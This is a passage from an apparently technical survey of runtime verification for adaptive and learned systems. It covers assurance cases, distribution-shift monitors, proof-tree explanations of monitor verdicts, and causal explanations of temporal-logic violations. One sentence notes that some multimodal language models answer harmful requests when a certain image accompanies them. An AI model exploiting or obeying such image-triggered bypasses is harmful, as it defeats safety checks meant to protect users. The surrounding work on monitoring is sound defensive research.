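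The developers can verify R4 before the vehicle enters the water, because it concerns only the controller. They use a model checker to show that the controller always falls back to zero speed in time, never deadlocks and carries out every plan it makes. They put these results into a partial assurance case. R1 to R3 depend on how fast the sensors will be working, so the developers leave placeholders for them in the argument.

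The controller fills them at runtime. For a single sensor, the expected number of accurate measurements in 10 metres is roughly the measurement rate times the probability that a measurement is accurate times the travel time. With invented figures of 5 measurements a second, an accuracy of 0.9 and a speed of 2 metres a second, this is 5 × 0.9 × 5 = 22.5, which meets R1. If the rate falls to 4 a second, the expected number drops to 18, which violates R1, and the vehicle has to adapt. Slowing to 1.5 metres a second, with the same accuracy, would raise the number to 24 and meet R1 again. If each measurement takes 3 joules, the slower speed uses 80 joules over the 10 metres, so R2 holds too. The controller verifies the alternatives, picks the one that meets the requirements and uses the fewest resources, and inserts the results into the assurance case.

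ENTRUST stores a new version of the case after every reconfiguration. An auditor can look up the evidence for the configuration that was active at the time of an accident, and an operator can review a major change before approving it. The evidence also shows why a configuration was chosen, because R3 ranks those that passed. It explains a stop less clearly, because the controller selects zero speed both when no configuration meets the requirements and when verification does not finish within two seconds. An engineer would need to find out which happened before deciding whether to repair a sensor or install a faster processor.

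The argument also rests on some claims that nobody checks at runtime. ENTRUST assumes that the managed system and its requirements are correct, and it justifies the accuracy of the probability models by citing good engineering practice. If a fouled sensor produces accurate measurements with probability 0.6 but the model still uses 0.9, the assurance case will include a wrong result as evidence, even though the calculation was done correctly. Calinescu and colleagues tried the method on two proof-of-concept systems, a simulated underwater vehicle and a currency-trading service.

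### Learned components without a specification

Engineers can write down requirements for both the vehicle and the robot's route planner, but not for many learned components. An obstacle detector should report an obstacle whenever there is one, but no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show an obstacle. This is largely why engineers use a neural network for the task.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, a 2025 framework by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, recommends monitoring surrogates, which are measurable quantities that tend to change when a component stops meeting its real requirement. Engineers first list the requirements, then identify the inputs, outputs and intermediate results that could endanger each one. They monitor each of these, test the monitors, and keep logs of the system in use. A monitor that leaves out one input can miss a failure. For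 example, some language models that accept both text and images will answer a harmful request if a certain image comes with it, so a monitor has to check the two together.

An adaptive system can adapt in response to an alarm from such a monitor, perhaps by slowing down or switching to a simpler component. What the alarm shows depends on the surrogate.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The most common surrogate is how closely an input resembles the component's training data. Accuracy can fall sharply when the two differ. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025), one image classifier was right on 94 per cent of test images from the kind of setting it had trained on, but on only 24 to 27 per cent of images of the same sorts of object in other settings, such as in autumn or by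 water.

A monitor can detect an unfamiliar input by measuring the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training example, or by using the network's own confidence, which is often lower on unfamiliar inputs. It raises an alarm when the distance rises above a set threshold or the confidence falls below one. None of the six detectors the team compared was best on every set of images. The nearest-example method had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on photographs from wildlife cameras but only 0.54 on images of office objects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shifted images a detector flags and the share of familiar images it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 0.5.

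Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use these unreliable alarms to estimate something more useful, the network's current accuracy. Let TPR be the share of shifted inputs that raise an alarm, TNR the share of familiar inputs that do not, and t the share of recent inputs that raised one. If p is the true share of shifted inputs, then

t = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p), so p = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

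If TPR is 0.9, TNR is 0.8 and 34 per cent of recent inputs raised an alarm, the estimate of p is (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.2. Familiar inputs account for 16 of the 34 percentage points, so nearly half the alarms are false even though the detector is fairly good.

The second step estimates the network's overall accuracy by averaging its accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, with weights 1 − p and p. The team's medical network, which outlines polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) in colonoscopy images, had an accuracy of 0.87 on familiar images. With p = 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.33 on shifted images, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.76. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label the new images.

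The team tested the method on five datasets by mixing familiar and shifted images in varying proportions. The estimates were typically within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true accuracy. They were usually no better than assuming that the accuracy measured before deployment still held if shifts were rare, but their error was often at least ten times smaller than that assumption's if shifts were common.

The figure for shifted inputs is the weak point of the estimate, because performance varies from one shift to another. The polyp network scored 0.33 on images from one outside collection, and 0.71 and 0.74 on images from two others. With 0.71 in place of 0.33, the estimate above would be 0.84. The engineers have to choose the figure from the shifted data they already have, and later shifts may not resemble that data. Most of the tests also used batches in which all or none of the images were shifted,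 and errors were much larger on mixed batches.

The same study calculates whether such alarms save money. It sets the cost of a correct detection at 635 dollars per patient, a missed polyp at 6,735, and a doctor's intervention after an alarm at 1,905 or 1,955, depending on whether the network would have been wrong. Having a doctor examine every case costs about 1,925. Without a detector, the network became more expensive than the doctor once more than about 40 per cent of images were shifted, and adding a detector raised that threshold to about 90 per cent. The costs are illustrative, but the method is sensible because it makes developers price both false and missed alarms.

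Monitors that compare groups of inputs involve a trade-off between speed and sensitivity. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on aerial and satellite images, one statistical detector caught few shifts in small windows of data and more as the windows grew. Larger windows take longer to fill, and a moving robot may reach an obstacle before the window is full.

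An alarm of this kind shows that an input, or a group of inputs, scored as unusual on a particular measure, but not whether the output was wrong. On the office objects, accuracy was 0.40 on familiar images, 0.30 on product photographs and between 0.11 and 0.13 on art and clip art, so equally justified alarms can accompany very different losses of accuracy. The absence of an alarm does not prove that an output is correct either, since the polyp network failed on 13 per cent of familiar images.

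### Conditions under which a component is trusted

Engineers can often say plainly under what conditions a component works. Suppose the delivery robot's developers tested its obstacle detector in good light and at low speed. They can then write the rule "whenever the robot relies on the detector, the light is at least 50 lux and the robot's speed is at most 1 metre a second". An ordinary monitor can check this rule exactly, without a definition of an obstacle. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes an architecture for aerospace systems that combines statistical analysis of the AI components with temporal and probabilistic monitors.

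The same set of conditions can include legal limits. *Runtime verification and AI* (Colombo, Pace and Seychell, 2025) examines an AI-assisted system for finding litter in rural Malta. It discusses risks from data, incorrect results, safety and the law, and concentrates on the law, drawing on Maltese technology guidelines and EU legislation, including the rules for drones. No formula defines litter in an aerial picture, but a monitor could check where and how high a drone flies. The paper proposes surrounding the system with a monitoring harness. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, is only one part of this harness, which also collects and analyses data more generally. An inspector needs those data to find out how the system has behaved over a season.

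When the robot's rule raises an alarm, the operators learn that the robot is relying on the detector where nobody has shown it to be reliable. The alarm also shows which condition failed, which suggests a remedy, such as turning on the lights. But the detector may still work well at 45 lux, or the light meter may be dirty. A good light reading also doesn't rule out trouble from something the developers never listed, such as a freshly polished floor. If the robot hits a box in the dark, the alarm makes darkness a plausible cause, but someone would have to repeat the approach with the lights on to find out.

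### Disagreement over time and between sensors

A third kind of check looks for outputs that cannot all be right, and needs neither the training data nor a list of safe conditions. If the robot's camera network detects a wall in one frame, it should still detect that wall a tenth of a second later. If the network also estimates the robot's position, the estimate should roughly match the position calculated from the wheels' rotation. The second condition is easy to write in signal temporal logic: always (|camera position − wheel position| ≤ 0.5 metres). Its robustness value shows how close the difference between the two estimates is to the limit.

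Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) review monitors for robot perception in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. They treat detecting such inconsistencies, including those inside the network, as one of three main ways to predict failures. The other two are learning from past successes and failures, and estimating uncertainty or spotting unfamiliar inputs. They also argue that monitors should cover the whole robot and how its modules interact over time. Checks between sensors are well suited to this.

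If the robot's two position estimates differ by two metres, at least one is wrong by a metre or more. This disagreement is stronger evidence than an alarm about unfamiliar inputs because it establishes an actual error, but it does not show which estimate is wrong. For example, the wheels may have slipped on a wet floor while the camera network was right. A third source can help if it does not share a weakness with one of the others. Two camera networks trained on the same pictures may both miss the same glass door, so they agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

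Rules that are too simple cause false alarms. A robot riding in a lift changes position without turning its wheels, and a person who steps behind a pillar disappears from view, so a rule that forbids either will report a fault where there is none. Engineers can add exceptions, but each exception can also hide real faults.

### Errors and unequal treatment

Sometimes a component's output can be checked only later. At the end of a route, for example, the robot can compare the charge it used with its battery predictor's estimate. A monitor can average the error over the last 50 routes and raise an alarm when the average underestimate exceeds, say, 5 per cent. This measures the component's performance directly instead of through a surrogate, but detecting a change takes many routes, and the average can hide a serious error on one of them.

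An obstacle detector does not normally receive the right answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) partly replaces them with labels from a second, much larger network, though these may also be wrong. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. The classifier's true error rate passed the permitted limit at time 600, and their monitor raised the alarm at about 760, so the classifier ran beyond its limit for about 160 time steps. A comparison method whose estimates varied more raised the alarm at about 800, and another never did.

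Checking fairness also requires statistics, because a single decision rarely reveals unequal treatment. Suppose the robot is late for 12 of 100 deliveries in one district and 20 of 100 in another. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so chance could easily explain it. The same rates over 1,000 deliveries in each district would leave little doubt that the difference is real. An alarm would then show that the districts receive different service, but not whether the planner favours one district or the other has more stairs. The monitor also needs the district of each delivery as input. The equivalent information about people, such as their gender or race, is harder to obtain. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* cites work showing that credit-scoring systems can learn biases about gender or race even when those variables are absent from the training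 data. A monitor given only such a system's inputs could not compare the groups.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the monitor applies it to 500 independent windows of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99 per cent. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, although they may need more evidence before they react.

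### Components that keep learning

All these checks depend on facts about a particular version of the component. If the obstacle detector learns from new images, its internal representation changes, and distances to the stored representations of the old training examples no longer mean the same thing. The developers' limit of 50 lux came from tests of the old version, so it may now be too strict or too lax. Engineers also need to measure TPR and TNR again, because every estimate of accuracy uses them. Consistency checks can weaken without visible signs. If engineers train the camera network on positions calculated from the wheels, the two estimates will agree more often, including when the wheels slip.

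Checks on the error rate cope better, because they concern results rather than the inside of the component. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested such a monitor on image classifiers, including ones that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive. With strong noise in the images, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method. It raised no alarm on unshifted images, or during a gradual shift in which errors increased but remained below the permitted limit. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might well have raised an alarm during that shift. Under the strong noise, only the classifier that did not adapt remained over the limit for the whole test. The early alarms for the others were correct, but those classifiers later recovered, so an operator would also need to know when the problem ended.

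*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* recommends regularly recalibrating monitors using operational logs. This keeps the thresholds current, but someone has to check the logged cases first. Suppose the robot has missed several boxes during a month in a dim warehouse. If the engineers add that month's images to the detector's reference data without checking them, dim images will count as familiar, and the alarms will stop even though the robot is still missing boxes.

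## How a monitor can show the derivation of its verdict

Anyone can find the violation of Rule A by reading the robot's six steps, but this is much harder when the trace has thousands of steps and the formula has many parts. Suppose the operators join ten rules into one formula with "and", and the monitor outputs "violated" after a week. An engineer must then work out which of the ten rules the robot broke, and at which step. Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, point out that returning the trace along with the verdict does not solve this problem, because the engineer must still repeat reasoning the monitor has already done. They propose that the monitor output this reasoning as a proof.

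### A proof tree for Rule A

Each step of the proof applies one rule from a fixed list. Francalanza and Cini give such a list for LTL. Their proof system is "local", meaning that each proof concerns a single trace, and it has separate rules for proving that a formula holds and that it fails. A monitor needs both kinds because its trace is unfinished, so the lack of a proof that a formula holds does not show that it fails.

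Rule A, always (low → next charging), needs only a few of these rules:

- A basic statement holds at step i if it is in that step's set, and fails if it is not.
- "next φ" fails at step i if φ fails at step i + 1.
- "φ → ψ" fails at step i if φ holds and ψ fails at step i.
- "always φ" fails from step i if φ fails at step i, or if "always φ" fails from step i + 1.

The last two are shortcuts. Francalanza and Cini write implication using "not" and "or", and "always" using an operator called "release", but their rules for those operators have the same effect.

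Applied to the robot's trace, the rules give a proof tree with seven nodes:

| Node | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule A fails from step 0 | node 2 |
| 2 | Rule A fails from step 1 | node 3 |
| 3 | Rule A fails from step 2 | node 4 |
| 4 | "low → next charging" fails at step 2 | nodes 5 and 6 |
| 5 | "low" holds at step 2 | the trace: step 2 is {low} |
| 6 | "next charging" fails at step 2 | node 7 |
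| 7 | "charging" fails at step 3 | the trace: step 3 is {} |

Node 1 is the verdict. Nodes 5 and 7 are the leaves, where the proof reaches the recorded events. The tree does not use the request, the delivery or the late charging at step 5.

The monitor can build the tree while the robot is running. After step 2, the monitor has two unfinished proofs of a violation. One still needs "charging" to fail at step 3, and the other needs Rule A to fail from step 3 onwards. When step 3 arrives without charging, the first proof is complete. The monitor also searches in parallel for a proof that the rule holds, and it stores unfinished proofs so that it never has to reread the trace.

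Francalanza and Cini prove that a verdict with such a proof is correct however the trace continues, but some correct verdicts have no proof in their system. To prove an "or" formula, the system has to prove one of its halves, so it can fail to prove formulas that every trace satisfies, such as "eventually p, or always not p". If p never occurs, neither half ever has a proof, and the monitor never reaches a verdict.

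### Deadlines and the smallest tree

Basic LTL cannot express real-time deadlines. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to MTL and presents a monitor, Explanator2, that outputs a proof tree for every step of the trace.

They also changed the rules for the temporal operators. In the earlier system, a proof about "always" moves along the trace one step at a time. If the robot first ran low without charging at step 10,000, the tree would begin with 10,001 nodes like the first three in the table. Explanator2's rules follow the definitions of the operators instead. "Always φ" fails if φ fails at some step within its time limit, so the tree goes straight to that step. This removes nodes 2 and 3 from the robot's tree, leaving five. Lima and colleagues believe this is easier to understand, because users think about operators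 in terms of their definitions.

Explanator2 requires a time limit on most operators that refer to the future, so it does not accept Rule A as written. But because it gives a verdict at every step, an engineer can drop "always" and reword the rule to refer to the past: "if the battery was low at the previous step, the robot is charging now". This formula fails at step 3 and holds at the other five. An ordinary monitor for Rule A, by contrast, outputs "violated" permanently after step 3.

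Adapted to the robot, one of the team's examples requires it to answer every request within three minutes during a shift. A shift starts at minute 58, a request arrives at minute 59, and the shift ends at minute 64 without an answer. The monitor evaluates the formula over the whole shift when the shift ends, so if it outputs only verdicts, it just reports a violation at minute 64. A tree also traces the violation to the request at minute 59 and the missing answers at minutes 60, 61 and 62.

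Often several trees prove the same verdict. Explanator2 outputs one with the fewest nodes, because small proofs tend to be easier to understand. Another example from the paper, again in the robot's terms, is the rule "the brake has been on since a moment, one to two seconds ago, when the door was closed and the doorway was clear". In the example, four steps fall within that period:

| Step | Brake on | Door closed | Doorway clear |
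|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no |

One way to prove that the rule fails is to show that the doorway was not clear at any of the four steps. This takes nine nodes, one for "since" and two for each step. A shorter proof uses the fact that the brake was off at step 3, which rules out steps 1 and 2 as the starting moment. It then only has to show that the door was not closed at steps 3 and 4. This proof takes six nodes.

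A third proof, also with six nodes, uses the brake and the doorway at steps 3 and 4. The monitor outputs only one of the two smallest trees. An engineer who receives the tree about the door might make sure the door is closed next time, but find that the rule still fails because something is standing in the doorway. A smallest tree shows one way to derive the verdict, and other methods are needed to find which events would have to change to reverse that verdict.

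Explanator2 finds a smallest tree by combining the smallest trees for the parts of the formula, without listing every possible tree. It discards a stored tree when a smaller, more recent one can replace it.

### Infinitely many values, finitely many proofs

MTL cannot handle the parcel numbers in the improved version of Rule B, because its events carry no data. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) extends the method again in a monitor called WhyMon, whose logic adds data values and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" to MTL. A proof that a rule holds for every parcel then seems to need a separate proof for each of infinitely many parcel numbers.

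WhyMon avoids needing a separate proof for every value by grouping values that the same proof can cover. If the formula and the relevant part of the trace mention only parcels 7 and 8, a proof for parcel 9 also works for every other parcel except 7 and 8. Three proofs are therefore enough: one for parcel 7, one for parcel 8 and one for all the rest.

This stops working if the formula can compare two variables. For example, when x and y take values that appear nowhere in the trace, "if x = y, then p(x, y)" holds if the values are different and fails if they are the same, so unmentioned values are no longer interchangeable. WhyMon therefore does not allow formulas to test whether two variables are equal, but it does let them compare a variable with a fixed value.

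When a formula has several variables, WhyMon groups their values in a partitioned decision tree. Each level divides one variable's possible values into groups, and each path ends in a proof that covers every combination of values on that path.

The paper's main example is a company policy that a manager of the author must approve a file within the seven days before publication. On day 0, Mallory becomes Alice's manager, Merlin becomes Bob's and Charlie's, and Mallory approves file 152. On day 4, Merlin approves file 163 and stops being Charlie's manager. On day 10, all three authors publish file 163, and Charlie also publishes file 152. The decision tree for day 10 has eight paths:

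| Author | File | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 163 | violated | Merlin approved it, but he is not her manager |
| Alice | any other | satisfied | she did not publish it that day |
| Bob | 163 | satisfied | his manager, Merlin, approved it six days earlier |
| Bob | any other | satisfied | he did not publish it that day |
| Charlie | 152 | violated | nobody approved it in the last seven days |
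| Charlie | 163 | violated | Merlin approved it, but is no longer his manager |
| Charlie | any other | satisfied | he did not publish it that day |
| anyone else | any | satisfied | they did not publish it that day |

These paths need only five different proofs, because the four cases in which the author did not publish the file share one.

### Trees as certificates

Fast monitors use complicated algorithms, and a bug in one could produce a wrong verdict. A proof tree lets users catch such errors, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. Both Explanator2 and WhyMon come with a checker, a separate program that uses the trace and the formula to test whether each node in the tree correctly applies a rule.

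The checker could have bugs too, so the researchers proved it correct using Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof for WhyMon's checker. WhyMon itself remains unverified, but this matters less because an invalid tree would fail the check. In February 2025, the team extended the checker to formulas with regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "a request, any number of retries, then a delivery".

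Researchers can also verify the monitor itself, as Basin, Dardinier and colleagues did for a closely related logic in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. Users can then trust the verdicts without checking each one, but Lima and colleagues note that verification alone does not show why the monitor reached a particular verdict.

If the checker accepts a tree, the verdict follows from the recorded events and the formula, but the record may be inaccurate. Suppose the robot did start charging at step 3, but the network lost the event. The monitor would output the same seven-node tree and the checker would accept it, even though the robot had kept the rule. Node 7 is vulnerable to this error because it depends on the absence of an event, and the trace is the same whether an event was lost or never happened.

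The formula may also be wrong. The original Rule B ignores parcel numbers, so a valid proof can show that a finished trace satisfies it even though one of two customers is still waiting.

Lima and colleagues write that their explanations give insight into the root causes of violations. This is true if the cause is an event in the trace, such as an unanswered request. The delivery robot's tree ends at the missing charging event, but the reason it was missing lies in the planner or its surroundings.

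### Trees as something to read

For human readers, WhyMon displays its trees as a table with a row for each step of the trace and a column for each part of the formula. Clicking on a verdict highlights the verdicts it follows from, so the user can work back to the events.

In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel (2024) used this display to develop a rule for detecting stolen accounts. The rule flags a user who logs in from two countries within about two and a half minutes. They tried it on 150 steps from a synthetic dataset modelled on the login records of a Norwegian telecommunications company. WhyMon flagged a user who logged in from Norway and then Romania, and the dataset labels the second login as an account takeover.

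The trees also revealed a mistake in an earlier version of the rule. One part of it amounted to "if the user logs in, the login is from this country". This is trivially true whenever the user does not log in, so its negation was false at steps where the researchers had expected it to be true. They realised they had simply meant that the user made no login attempts in between, and rewrote the formula.

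The display also drew the researchers' attention to the data. One user seemed to change country suspiciously often and turned out to account for about 45 per cent of all entries in the dataset. The researchers suspect an error in generating the data, or an administrator's account. No checker could have found either problem, because the proofs were valid. But the researchers had built the tool and written the formula themselves, so studies with other people are needed to show whether a robot's operators would do as well.

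### Running times

Producing trees adds little time to Explanator2's monitoring. On random traces of 100,000 events, it was about as fast as most of the other monitors tested when formulas referred only to the past, and slightly slower when they also referred to the future. It used more memory in both cases, because a proof can contain the entire trace.

Handling data adds more overhead in WhyMon. One test used a log of about 5 million steps from a Nokia project that collected data from mobile phones. The policy required anything deleted from one database to be deleted from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds to process the log, while MonPoly, a monitor that outputs the violating values without proofs, took 1 minute and 10 seconds on an equivalent formula. On the login data, WhyMon took 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of events, so it could barely have kept up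 with the live system. Its graphical display handles complex formulas poorly once the trace exceeds 500 steps.

WhyMon has a "light" mode that outputs trees only for violations. This makes the output shorter, but if a bug caused the monitor to miss a violation, there would be no tree for the checker to reject.

For large traces, Lima and colleagues suggest using a faster monitor such as MonPoly to find violations and WhyMon to explain fragments of the trace. The fragments have to reach back far enough. In the publishing example, a fragment covering only the last seven days would leave out day 0, when Merlin became Bob's manager. WhyMon would then wrongly report that Bob had violated the policy, even though its proof would be valid for the fragment.

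## Which events made the difference to the verdict

A smallest proof tree gives only one derivation of a verdict, so an engineer who wants to repair a run also needs to know which observations the verdict depended on. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) uses LTLf to define two kinds of answer for finished traces.

### Locking and unlocking observations

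A trace can be written as a list of observations, one for each statement at each step, including things that did not happen. The delivery robot's trace has four statements and six steps, which gives 24 observations, such as "low at step 2" and "no charging at step 3". A locked observation keeps its recorded value, while an unlocked one can take either value.

Let L be the set of all observations in a trace that violates a rule φ, and let E be some of them.

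- E is a **sufficient explanation** if every trace of the same length that agrees with the recorded one on E also violates φ, and no smaller part of E has this property.
- E is a **contrastive explanation** if some trace that agrees with the recorded one on everything in L except E satisfies φ, and no smaller part of E has this property.

Both definitions require that nothing in E is superfluous. A trace can still have several explanations of different lengths.

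The robot broke Rule A, always (low → next charging). The only sufficient explanation is "low at step 2 and no charging at step 3", because the battery was low only at step 2. If those two observations are fixed, the robot breaks the rule whatever values the other 22 take. Each of the two is also a contrastive explanation on its own, since the robot would have kept the rule if its battery had not been low at step 2, or if it had been charging at step 3.

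The same definitions explain why a trace satisfies a rule, with "satisfies" and "violates" swapped. If the run ends at step 5, the robot has kept Rule B, always (request → eventually delivery). The sufficient explanation is "delivery at step 4 and no request at step 5". The delivery answers any request up to step 4, so only a request at step 5 could go unanswered. The actual request at step 0 is not part of the explanation, because the robot would have kept the rule without it.

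In LTLf, "next charging" is false at the last step of a trace because no next step exists. If the robot's log stopped at step 2, "low at step 2" would therefore be a sufficient explanation by itself. An engineer who cuts a long log into pieces could create violations this way.

### How each kind determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Fionda and colleagues show that every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient explanations, and vice versa. This result was already known for classifiers.

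Changing a set of observations can repair the trace exactly when the set includes part of every sufficient explanation. If the set leaves out a sufficient explanation entirely, that explanation still guarantees the violation. If the set includes part of every sufficient explanation, the observations outside it contain no complete one, so they don't guarantee a violation, and some change within the set repairs the trace.

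Rule A has one sufficient explanation with two members, so it has two contrastive explanations with one member each. If the run were longer, and the robot also had a low battery at step 8 and did not charge at step 9, there would be two sufficient explanations, one for each breach. A repair would have to fix both breaches, and each can be fixed in two ways, so there would be four contrastive explanations. Ten separate breaches would give ten sufficient explanations and 1,024 contrastive ones.

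The definitions also work for the earlier rule about the brake, the door and the doorway, where they give four contrastive explanations:

- the door and the doorway at step 4
- the door and the doorway at step 3
- the doorway at step 2 and the brake at step 3
- the doorway at step 1 and the brake at step 3

Each has two members, so closing the door is never enough by itself.

### Finding the explanations

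Fionda and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions to a set of logical rules. Their program requires a trace that satisfies φ, and it has a separate constraint for each observation that fixes it to its recorded value. With all of these constraints on, there is no solution, because the recorded trace violates φ. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of these constraints that still leaves no solution, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal allows one.

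The MARCO algorithm finds both kinds together. For Rule A, it could start with all 24 locks and remove them one at a time, putting a lock back whenever its removal makes a solution possible. This leaves the pair "low at step 2, no charging at step 3", so the algorithm can skip every other set that contains both. It then tries all the locks except "low at step 2" and finds a solution, which gives the first contrastive explanation. Leaving out only "no charging at step 3" gives the second, and no untested sets remain.

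Checking that a set of changes works is NP-complete, and a single repaired trace is enough to confirm it. Checking that a set of locks guarantees a violation is coNP-complete, and it requires ruling out every trace that agrees with the locks. No known method for either check is fast on all large problems.

The team tested the program on 3,422 problems from six real event logs. Five of the logs came from a 2020 process-mining competition, and the sixth recorded the treatment of hospital patients with sepsis. Software learned the rules from each log. The solver had ten seconds of processor time per problem and found every explanation for about 30 per cent of the problems. It took 0.09 seconds on average to find the first sufficient explanation and about a second to find the first contrastive one, though in 155 cases it found no contrastive explanation in time.

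Among the completed problems, the median size was four to six observations for sufficient explanations and 12 to 20 for contrastive ones, depending on the log. The median number of sufficient explanations for a single trace ranged from 12 to 177. An engineer could easily read one of them but is unlikely to read 177, so a practical tool has to choose which to display, and the definitions don't specify how.

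An older tool, caupybara, tests candidate repairs in order of size. On an artificial trace with N separate breaches, it ran out of time when N exceeded 4, even when searching for only one contrastive explanation. The new program found all the contrastive explanations up to N = 12, where there are 4,096.

### From repairs to causes

Caupybara implements Meng and Alrajeh's (2025) definition of the minimal causes of a violation. Fionda and colleagues prove that these causes are exactly the contrastive explanations. Under Meng and Alrajeh's definition, the low battery at step 2 and the lack of charging at step 3 both caused the violation.

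The definition belongs to the counterfactual tradition, in which an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it (often called the "but-for" test). According to *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (Caltais, 2016), Halpern and Pearl argued that this test fails when a cause is a complex logical structure of several events. In their best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test.

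Halpern and Pearl describe the situation with equations. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy doesn't, Suzy's hits if she throws, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits. In the version that Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, adopt, an actual cause must meet three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. Some change to the cause prevents the effect, if certain other variables may be held at the values they actually had.
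3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle does not break, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

Sufficient explanations do not make this distinction. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) point out that "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws" are both minimal sufficient reasons for the broken bottle. They recommend actual causes for assigning blame, sufficient reasons for reproducing an outcome, and contrastive explanations for avoiding it.

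### When alternatives must be runs of a model

The contrastive explanations for LTLf allow any edit to the trace, whereas Finkbeiner and colleagues allow only alternatives that a model of the system can produce. They write their rules in MITL, a form of metric temporal logic whose time limits must be intervals rather than exact moments. They model systems as networks of timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks.

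Their example can be adapted to two robots that share a narrow passage. Crossing it takes exactly three minutes, and the robots must never be in it together. A single command, "switch", moves a robot into the passage or out of it. Robot 1 switches at minutes 1 and 4, and robot 2 at minutes 2 and 5, so both are inside from minute 2 to minute 4.

Robot 2's two-minute wait is a but-for cause, because robot 2 could have waited until robot 1 had left. Robot 1's first switch is not a but-for cause on its own, because without it the second switch at minute 4 would have taken robot 1 into the passage while robot 2 was still there. The but-for test therefore has to combine the first switch with another event. The Halpern and Pearl method can hold fixed the fact that robot 1 was outside the passage after its second switch, which makes the first switch an actual cause by itself.

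A delay can have infinitely many lengths, so no program can try them one by one. To test a candidate cause, the method builds an automaton that follows the recorded run except at the candidate's events, where it allows any action or delay. It combines this automaton with the system model to remove runs the system could not produce. A model checker then searches the remaining runs for one without the violation. *Visual Explanations of Runtime Verification Verdicts*, a thesis from Utrecht, also extends a method based on Halpern and Pearl's work from LTL to timed rules and displays the causes in a trace viewer.

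Finkbeiner and colleagues tested their program on this example and on Fischer's protocol, a standard case in which several processes have to take turns. The runs contained 11 to 20 events, and the average cause contained between 1 and 3.2 events. Finding all the causes took from about two seconds to almost 26 minutes, so the program is better suited to analysing a fault afterwards than to monitoring a robot while it works.

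Using a model also changes which causes exist. An edit can repair a trace if some trace of the same length satisfies the rule, whereas a but-for cause exists only if some run of the model avoids the violation. If every possible run of a badly designed robot broke Rule A, no event in a particular run would have made the difference. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) notes a similar limit for actual causes in untimed systems.

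A model of the system can make an explanation much shorter. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe describe an arbiter that grants two users access to a resource but never grants it to user 2 once user 1 has made a request. Suppose the rule is that user 2 eventually gets access, and both users request it at every step forever. User 1's request at step 0 is enough to explain the violation if the explanation can rely on a model of the arbiter. Without the model, a sufficient explanation would have to include user 2's lack of access at each of infinitely many steps.

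Their explanations contain only inputs, which come from the environment, not outputs, which the system produces. For the delivery robot, requests and low-battery events are inputs, while delivering and charging are outputs. Suppose that, in a model of the robot, every delivery takes four steps and the planner always finishes an open delivery before charging. The sufficient explanation for breaking Rule A is then "request at step 0 and low at step 2". The explanation based on the trace alone left out the request because Rule A does not mention requests. This one includes it because, in the model, the open delivery kept the robot from charging. If the model has the planner's priorities wrong, this explanation may be wrong too.

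### Marking the relevant moments during a run

A monitor can compute some information about causes while the system runs. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by a weakness of ordinary STL monitors. For an "always" rule, the robustness value never rises during a run, so after a violation it doesn't show any later recovery or any later violation that is no worse.

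Take the robot's battery readings and the rule "always (charge ≥ 14)":

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge (per cent) | 31 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Ordinary monitor | 17 | 11 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Causation monitor | 17 | 11 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

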